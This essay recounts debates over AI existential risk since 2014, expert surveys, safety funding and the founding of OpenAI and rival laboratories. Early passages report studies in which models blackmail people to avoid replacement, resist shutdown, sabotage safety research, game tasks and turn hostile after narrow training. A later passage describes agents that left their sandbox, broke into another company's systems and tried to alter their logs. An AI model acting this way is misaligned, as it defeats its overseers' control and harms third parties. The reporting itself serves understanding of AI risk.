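In 2014 both sides were arguing about machines that nobody had built. Researchers can now place trained models in staged situations and record what they do. El Louadi argued in November 2025 that no one had observed lethal misalignment, and noted that chatbots tend to flatter their users, which he saw as the opposite of a cold pursuit of power. But flattery is itself an unintended result, because developers reward answers that people rate highly, and people sometimes prefer agreement to the truth.

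Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws, then asked it selected questions unrelated to code. About a fifth of its answers were harmful or hostile, and some recommended that AI should enslave people. The effect disappeared when the examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class. Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also sabotaged AI safety research in 12 per cent of trials, although nobody had trained it to do that.

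These results support Russell's worry that training can produce goals nobody chose, but they fit less well with the picture of a machine that cares only about pi. The models seem to have picked up a general character, as if one kind of bad behaviour implied others, probably from human writing. Orthogonality may hold in principle while training produces a much narrower range of goals.

Researchers have also looked for instrumental convergence. In *Agentic Misalignment*, another Anthropic study from 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several companies an ordinary business goal and access to the email of a fictional firm. When the firm planned to replace a model, or changed direction and came into conflict with the model's goal, models from every developer sometimes blackmailed people or leaked secrets. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96 per cent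 of trials. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to succeed, and they knew of no such case in real use.

Shutdown is a more direct test, because survival is first on Bostrom's list. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown to finish a simple task, even when told to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated an early version of the experiment and found that the resistance vanished when the instructions stated plainly that shutdown took priority over the task. This suggests that the models resisted more from confusion about what the user wanted than from a wish to survive. In later trials, Palisade still found some resistance under clearer instructions, though the amount depended heavily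 on the model and the wording.

Bostrom's argument also requires a machine that pursues its goal consistently, and the evidence on this point has been more favorable to the critics. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, published early in 2026, Alexander Hägele and colleagues distinguished errors that consistently lean in one direction from errors that vary between attempts. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of inconsistent errors. The researchers concluded that future failures might look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

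## What AI experts and the public believed

Both sides in the argument over the 2014 and 2015 warnings claimed that the experts agreed with them. The Marginal Revolution blog post *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, and presented the views of people who were, starting with Etzioni. Defenders of the warnings replied with their own list of eminent researchers who shared the worry. Such lists show that a view has respectable supporters, but their compilers can leave out researchers who disagree. Surveys are better evidence, though their results depend heavily on who replies and how the question is worded.

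Researchers disagreed about the future of machine intelligence long before 2014. Müller and Bostrom (2016) recall in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s. About half of those who answered a question on the risk of machines taking over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. At a 2006 conference, 41 per cent of 123 participants thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent thought they never would.

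### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013. They published a short version in 2014, and Bostrom used the results in his book. They asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Of the 549 people they asked, 170 (31 per cent) replied. The median estimates were an even chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Once such a machine existed, the median estimate of the chance of superintelligence was 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within thirty. On average, respondents gave a 31 per cent chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad.

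The four groups differed a good deal:

| Group | Replies | Even chance of human-level AI by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
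| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

The second group supplied 42 per cent of the replies and was the most worried. Its members had chosen to attend conferences about building general AI, which Müller and Bostrom had hosted. This supports the sceptics' claim that the headline figures exaggerated the concern of mainstream researchers. But even the most-cited authors, only 29 of whom replied, put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8 per cent on average.

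People who think the subject is nonsense may not bother to answer a survey about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to respond to "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the majority who had not replied expected later dates, but three answers are too few to tell us much.

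### Etzioni's poll and its two readings

In March 2016 the AAAI sent a one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it honours for sustained contributions to AI. The AAAI gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied (41 per cent). None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never. In an article about the poll in *MIT Technology Review*, Etzioni wrote that few of the people who should really know believed AI was a threat to humanity.

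Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll and chosen "more than 25 years". He and Dafoe pointed out that Müller and Bostrom had asked about harm, and that over half of the most-cited authors who replied had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15 per cent or more. Etzioni's dates were also about what one would expect from the earlier survey.

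Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could as easily have written that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That would have been wrong too, because a Fellow who thought superintelligence slightly more likely than not by 2100 had to tick the same box as one who was certain of it. But Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point, because a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive doesn't measure how dangerous it would be. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

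### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has put similar questions to much larger groups. In 2016 and 2022 its researchers invited people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and from 2023 they drew on six conferences and journals. They asked about more capable machines than Müller and Bostrom had, ones that can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the next two. Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives results from a fourth, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

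| Survey | Replies analysed | Response rate | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The predicted date for machines to be able to do every task hardly changed in six years. It then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

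The researchers also asked about Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. They described an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 29 per cent of respondents thought the argument was probably right and 50 per cent thought it was probably wrong. The median answer in 2022 and 2023 was "about even". The researchers also asked how likely it was that machines would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching the human level, and the median answer was 10 per cent in all three surveys. Both sides can cite these answers, but the answers are compatible, because a tenfold acceleration might still take more than two years to produce such machines.

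The median researcher in 2016, 2022 and 2023 gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run result would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 58 per cent gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. More than half also said that other people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. The share who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 70 per cent in 2023.

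Most of these researchers were optimists, but a typical optimist still saw a higher risk of catastrophe than engineers would accept in a bridge or an aircraft. Neither side could therefore claim them as allies without leaving out part of what they believed.

### How wording and silence move the numbers

In 2023, the forecast date for machines being able to do every job was about 70 years later than the date for every task. Yet jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Before answering about all jobs, respondents had to consider particular ones, such as surgeon, and name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. This may have made the obstacles more vivid, but Grace and colleagues do not know the full explanation.

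A subtler change in the question moved the dates almost as much. The researchers asked half of the respondents in what year the chance of human-level AI would reach 50 per cent, and the other half how likely it was to arrive within a fixed number of years. The first group's answers put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two, so it is not reliable to within a decade.

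Answers about extinction also seem to have depended on how the question was worded. In 2023, 47 per cent of those who answered a general question gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. When the question specified that this would happen through people's inability to control AI, 51 per cent of those who answered gave at least that chance. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. The gap is small enough to be partly chance, but it suggests that a specific story makes the danger easier to imagine.

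Portfolio reports that by December 2024 the median answer to the general question had doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. Opinion shifted less than this suggests, since the mean rose only from about 16 to 18 per cent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few of them change their minds.

The answers depend even more on who gives them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered almost the same question before a talk on the subject. Their median was in the range of 40 to 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among the researchers surveyed in 2023. A 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite asked about extinction from AI by 2100. AI experts gave a median of 3 per cent, and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political events, gave 0.38 per cent.

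To limit and check for bias in who replied to its 2016 survey, AI Impacts left the topic out of the invitation, paid people to take part, and compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents. The non-respondents were more senior and averaged about 4,500 citations each, against 2,700 for respondents. This probably had little effect on the forecast dates, because neither seniority nor citations predicted a respondent's forecast. A newer source of bias may matter more. The leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names, so their staff are probably underrepresented.

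### Inside the companies and outside them

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at a leading AI company, and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, although 16 of the interviews included doubts about explosive growth, often because of limits on computing power or data.

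Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often thought it would need a conceptual breakthrough, particularly in choosing which ideas are worth pursuing. Each group had an explanation for the other's view. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen one earlier objection after another that "turned out to be false". Academics replied that companies have to impress investors, and one said that a colleague who raised the subject risked looking like a crackpot. Both explanations are plausible, because people inside the companies see more of the evidence, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join them.

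The figure of 20 out of 25 is not a reliable estimate for the whole profession, because Field and colleagues found many of their participants through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts. They make no claim about a consensus.

In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 authors of AI papers about the same danger. According to Playtech's Romanian report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30 per cent thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent thought it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect to be good. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in what appears to be the same poll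 wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

An MIT study of June 2026 gives more alarming figures, but for events far less extreme than extinction. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), 272 specialists in AI risk considered 24 kinds of danger and judged that 18 of them each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if no further action was taken. However, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, and people who specialise in a risk are likely to take it seriously.

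The subject has certainly become respectable. Horvitz convened the 2009 panel that doubted an intelligence explosion. In September 2026 he joined Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the authors of Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

### What newspapers printed and the public thought

Horvitz also helped measure press coverage of AI. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated its optimism, and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. Coverage rose steeply from late 2009, and optimistic articles were two to three times as common as pessimistic ones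 throughout the period. But the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s.

This last finding is based on little data. Across the thirty years, the workers marked only 231 mentions of losing control, and one worker's vote was enough for a mention to count. When Fast and Horvitz checked that rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. But they found a similar rise in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, so the trend was probably real.

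Polls from the time show that many people were already worried. Fast and Horvitz cite a British Science Association poll in which one person in three considered the rise of AI a threat to humanity. Monmouth University found in 2015 that 44 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could threaten the existence of the human race. It repeated the question in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, and found 55 per cent. In mid-2025 YouGov found 43 per cent of Americans concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. YouGov's stronger wording probably lowered its figure, so the polls do not show a clear rise or fall over the decade.

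Experts and the public disagree more sharply about jobs. In 2024, 73 per cent of American AI experts expected AI to be good for jobs, compared with 23 per cent of adults in general, according to Pew Research Center findings reported in PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing*. The article suggests that this optimism is unsurprising from people who present papers at AI conferences.

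It is hard to show that Hawking, Musk and Gates changed anyone's mind. Newspaper coverage began to rise more than four years before the first warning, around the time of a front-page story about Horvitz's panel. Some *Times* articles in 2015 named Musk and Hawking as worried, so the warnings added to the coverage that Fast and Horvitz counted. But AI was improving quickly in the same years, and the polls were taken after the warnings had started, so they provide no earlier figure for comparison. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments showed that reading about existential risk can make people more worried. It is therefore plausible that the warnings had some influence, but the experiments did not measure how much they had or how long it lasted.

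Expert opinion before and after the warnings can at least be compared roughly. In 2013, before the celebrity warnings, the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 8 per cent on average. In 2023, respondents to the much larger AI Impacts survey put it at 9 per cent in answer to nearly the same question. The groups are different, but one would expect a bigger gap if the warnings had transformed expert opinion.

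### The forecasts against the record

Forecasts of human-level AI from 2012 to 2016 mostly pointed to the 2040s or later, so they are still open. The 2016 AI Impacts survey also asked about narrower milestones, and some of those can now be checked:

| Milestone | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Robots missed the date |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by 2023 |
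| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | AI did so in 2025 |
| Routinely prove new theorems good enough for top journals | About 2060 | Largely achieved in 2026 |

The researchers were too optimistic about manual skills and far too pessimistic about mathematics. Hinton overestimated how quickly AI would take over a profession, a decade before most other people did. In 2016 he predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes an interview in which he explained that cheaper readings had led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on one former student who disliked talking to people.

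More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The biggest surprise was in mathematics. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey thought it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given such an event a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

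Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so he had a stake in the result, but he also reported the forecasts that came true. Most people had expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. Forecasts over shorter periods have also been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecaster expected a score of 40 per cent on a very hard mathematics test by the end of 2025, and the best model scored 40.7 per cent. The same forecasters underestimated AI's score on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

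Forecasters have since raised their expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026, experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. All three groups expected AI to manage tasks of three to three and a half hours by the end of 2026. According to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April.

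This record weakens any argument that AI must be far from human ability because most experts think so. It gives much less support to the warnings, since a machine can prove theorems decades earlier than experts predicted without being dangerous. The answers about an intelligence explosion remain untested. The researchers asked what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and machines cannot yet do that.

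## What the warnings led to

The warnings of 2014 and 2015 brought money into research on making AI safe. They did not slow AI down, but few of the people who gave them had asked for that. The fears behind the warnings also led Musk and others to found OpenAI, whose chatbot ChatGPT set off a commercial race seven years later. Whether the warnings reduced the danger depends on whether the safety research lowered it more than the race raised it, and on how much of either would have happened anyway.

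### Ten million dollars for safety research

Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute followed directly from its open letter of January 2015. He said he agreed with "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre that Musk advised, announced that most of the money would pay for technical research and the rest for work in economics, law, ethics and policy.

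The research priorities attached to the letter became the agenda for the grants. Russell, Tegmark and the researcher Daniel Dewey, who later published the priorities in a journal, divided the technical work into four problems: proving that a system meets its specification, checking that the specification is what people really want, protecting the system from attackers, and correcting it once it is running. The second problem arises because a machine might meet its specification perfectly and still do something nobody wants, such as drying up a river to water the farms.

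On 1 July 2015 the institute announced awards of about 7 million dollars to 37 teams, out of nearly 300 applicants, an average of roughly 190,000 dollars a team for up to three years. Three of the teams planned to study how a machine could learn what people want by watching them, and one, at MIRI, planned to study how to keep a superintelligence's interests aligned with human values. Others would work on AI that explains its decisions, on jobs and on weapons. The grants were not limited to researchers who feared an intelligence explosion. Dietterich, by then president of the AAAI, had thought engineers could block one by limiting a machine's resources, and he won a grant to study how a system can act cautiously in situations that its designers never anticipated.

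The grants also supported institutes. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, and the Cambridge centre shared £1 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). In 2016 Hawking spoke at the opening of another Cambridge centre, for the future of intelligence, and Russell founded a centre at Berkeley to study how to make AI compatible with human interests. Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in 2024.

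Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that added $1.186 million to Musk's money, published an unusually frank account of the programme. It thought the biggest risk was that the research might not be useful. Deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winning projects, so much of the work concerned kinds of AI that nobody went on to build. This may have been because the institute had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong teams from leading institutions had withdrawn.

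The programme probably mattered more for the people it involved than for any particular result. According to Open Philanthropy, it was the first formal call for proposals in the field. Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, helped review the applications. Owain Evans, who won a grant, later led the group that discovered emergent misalignment. In 2017 Paul Christiano, another winner, and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of training AI from human judgments. Companies still use versions of this method to make chatbots follow instructions. It also made ChatGPT pleasant enough to attract a mass public, so safety research helped start the AI race.

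There is reasonable evidence that the subject became respectable. Support for safety research in the AI Impacts surveys grew after 2016, and nearly all of the rise came by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The letter and the grants may have contributed, but AI also became much more capable in those years, which would have worried some researchers anyway.

### A rival to Google

On 25 May 2015, while the institute was still choosing its winners, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether people could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. Vinge had made the same argument in 1993 to show that nobody could prevent the singularity,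 but Altman used it as a reason to build AI himself.

Altman shared the previous year's fears. In a blog post that February, he had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In June he proposed to Musk that the project should create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement", and that a board of five should decide how to use it for the good of the world. He suggested himself, Musk, Gates and two other technology billionaires as its members. Musk replied, "Agree on all", but Gates did not join.

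Musk later gave a simpler explanation, telling a court in 2026 that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The quarrel may well explain why Musk took part. But he was testifying in his own lawsuit eleven years afterwards. The emails are better evidence, and they show that the proposal came from Altman.

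OpenAI began as a non-profit on 11 December 2015. Its founders wrote in their founding post (OpenAI, 2015) that human-level AI could benefit society enormously or do as much damage "if built or used incorrectly". When it came within reach, they wrote, the world would need a leading laboratory that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. They also wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The word "safely" is missing from the version now on OpenAI's website, but it appears in the copy that the Future of Life Institute posted on 11 December in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015).

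OpenAI's founders and other backers committed 1 billion dollars, a hundred times the 10 million Musk had promised for safety research grants. In an email three weeks earlier, Musk had insisted on a figure far above 100 million dollars "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He eventually gave OpenAI at least 38 million, nearly four times what he had promised for the grants. OpenAI spent some of its money on safety research, but most of its work was on making AI more capable.

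The founders also discussed an intelligence explosion in private. In its founding post, OpenAI had promised that researchers would be strongly encouraged to publish. Three weeks later, in January 2016, a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research openly might make the world more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, accepted part of the argument. He wrote that if takeoff was sudden and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, although openness was useful for recruiting in the meantime, and Musk answered, "Yup."

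### How one rival became several

OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent any one person or company from controlling a superintelligence. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. By September 2017, his colleagues feared that Musk himself could gain that control. OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, so the founders were negotiating over a company that could raise it. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes the dispute over who would run the company. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid a dictatorship based on general AI, and that the structure he wanted would let him become dictator if he chose. Musk ended the talks within ten minutes.

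In January 2018 Musk emailed the others that OpenAI was heading for "certain failure relative to Google", and he soon proposed attaching it to his car company, Tesla. Brockman's reply to the first email shows how hard it was to compete while being careful. He wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and said OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. But in the same message he proposed expanding from 100 staff at the end of 2018 to 900 at the end of 2020. Musk left the board in February 2018.

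People then founded more laboratories because they feared that an unsafe one would lead the field. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because of disagreements over safety. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had a powerful chatbot, Claude, but Amodei held it back to avoid starting a race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race started anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

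Musk registered his own AI company, xAI, in March 2023. Later that month he signed a Future of Life Institute letter that asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but none did. When he introduced xAI publicly in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. Altman had reached the same conclusion in his first email, and OpenAI was now one of the rivals Musk wanted to beat.

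In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its founding purpose. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's lawyers answered that he was a former backer who now wanted other people's work so that xAI could catch up. A November 2015 email released by OpenAI weakens his case a little, because in it he suggested that "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company beside a charity, would probably be better. In May 2026 a jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so no court has decided who was right. Musk said he would appeal, as PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported.

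There is a strong case that the fears increased the danger in one way, by adding competitors, which makes it harder for any one of them to slow down. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all have founders who said they were afraid of what somebody else would build. But Google, Facebook and Baidu were already spending heavily on AI in 2014, and many of the people OpenAI hired would otherwise have worked for them. Google also had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT and was slow to release it. OpenAI probably brought the public race forward, but nobody knows whether by one year or five.

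It is less clear that the public warnings caused the race between AI laboratories. Musk gave the $10 million because he saw who had signed the letter, but he and Altman founded OpenAI because of fears that they already had and that did not depend on press coverage. The public statements contributed more to the grants than to the race, though they made it easier to recruit researchers to a laboratory that promised to be careful.

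### From research to prohibition

The letter of January 2015 asked only for research. Later statements named worse dangers and asked for more:

| Date | Danger named | Request | Leaders of AI companies who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | "Potential pitfalls" | More research | DeepMind's founders, Musk |
| March 2023 | Loss of control, among others | A six-month pause in training the largest models | Musk |
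| May 2023 | Extinction | "A global priority" | Heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Loss of control and extinction, among others | A ban on superintelligence, with conditions for lifting it | None from the leading companies |
| September 2026 | An intelligence explosion | Reporting, limits and emergency plans | OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder |

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Gates, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it. The statement committed them to nothing specific, and it was short enough that people could sign it even if they disagreed about other questions, including whether an intelligence explosion would happen.

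In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed. So did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, which showed how far concern had spread beyond the people who met in Puerto Rico in 2015. The heads of the companies trying to build superintelligence did not sign, although they had said that AI might kill everyone.

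The paper that Chan and colleagues published on 28 September 2026 came from people closer to AI development. Three of its 22 authors, Hinton, Bengio and Horvitz, had signed the 2015 letter. According to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), the other 19 include Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who wrote in a personal capacity. The 2015 letter described a feedback loop that depended on money and human researchers. Chan and colleagues describe one in which AI systems do the research, and they think it could compress years of progress into months or less.

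Chan and colleagues are still cautious about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, points out that they list several things that might prevent it, including shortages of computing power. Hawking and his co-authors were just as cautious in 2014, but they could point only to progress by human engineers. Chan and colleagues can cite company figures on how much of the work AI already does.

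They also explain why speed would be dangerous in itself. AI might design viruses and vaccines equally fast, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. A country with a modest lead in AI might turn it into a decisive military advantage, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. Neither example requires a machine with goals of its own, so neither depends on Bostrom's argument about why a superintelligence would harm people.

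Chan and colleagues treat loss of control as a separate danger and illustrate it with a real incident. OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 AI agents to complete cybersecurity tests separately. The agents communicated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to alter the records of their actions. Stan reports that OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models. In 2014, Musk had doubted that companies could contain a superintelligence. These agents were far from superintelligent, but they got past OpenAI's barriers before people regained control.

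Chan and colleagues want governments to act, whereas the signatories of 2015 wanted grants. Companies would have to report how far they have automated their research and allow permanent outside auditors. Governments would prepare a limit on how fast capabilities grow, the option to shut down dangerous experiments, and international agreements to slow progress, with ways of checking that other countries comply. There would also be emergency plans for losing control of an AI system. They want all of this ready in advance because an intelligence explosion would move faster than governments normally make policy. Their request is the most specific of the five, though it stops short of the ban that Hinton and Bengio had supported a year earlier.

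### Company leaders and the singularity

By then the heads of AI companies were using the word "singularity" to describe the present. Altman wrote in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In January 2026 Musk posted that "we have entered the Singularity."

Altman's version is much milder than Vinge's. He wrote that the singularity happens "bit by bit" and predicted what AI would do in each of the next two years, which he could not have done if he had reached Vinge's opaque wall. He described a gradual acceleration, closer to Kurzweil's idea, in which AI had begun to help its own developers. Musk's post was too short to show which meaning he intended. Neither remark is evidence that an intelligence explosion has begun.

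The same companies were also talking about slowing down. Amodei had urged the industry to do so in a September 2026 essay, and on 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that a pause in AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not develop the technology first. But he said people needed to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He also wanted governments to block models that reached certain ability levels without matching improvements in safety.

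Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Eleven years earlier, Altman had thought its development almost certainly impossible to stop. OpenAI suggested measuring ability for these limits by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared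 Kaplan replied within a week that companies could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable.

Both proposals depend on cooperation between companies that exist because their founders did not trust one another. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic makes this worse. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices to attract staff and customers. But Anthropic has to stay near the front to have that influence, so it also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster.

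### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Many people suspect that company leaders talk about danger because it helps their companies. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which attracts investors, and a rich company may find strict rules easier to follow than a small competitor would. An email Altman wrote in June 2015 gives this suspicion some support. He and Musk had been considering a public letter in favour of regulation, and Altman thought it best to start the laboratory first and publish the letter afterwards. But he had also told Musk that the laboratory would "aggressively support all regulation".

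Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticises Anthropic's delay of a training run. Anthropic had joined the stock market only 11 days earlier, in the largest share offering on record. Nobody outside the company had seen the run's original date or would see it start, so only Anthropic could confirm the delay. Its October filing for investors had already listed a delay of more than a month as a business risk. The products that earned money that autumn came out on time. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, but this proves little, because many index funds had to buy them that afternoon.

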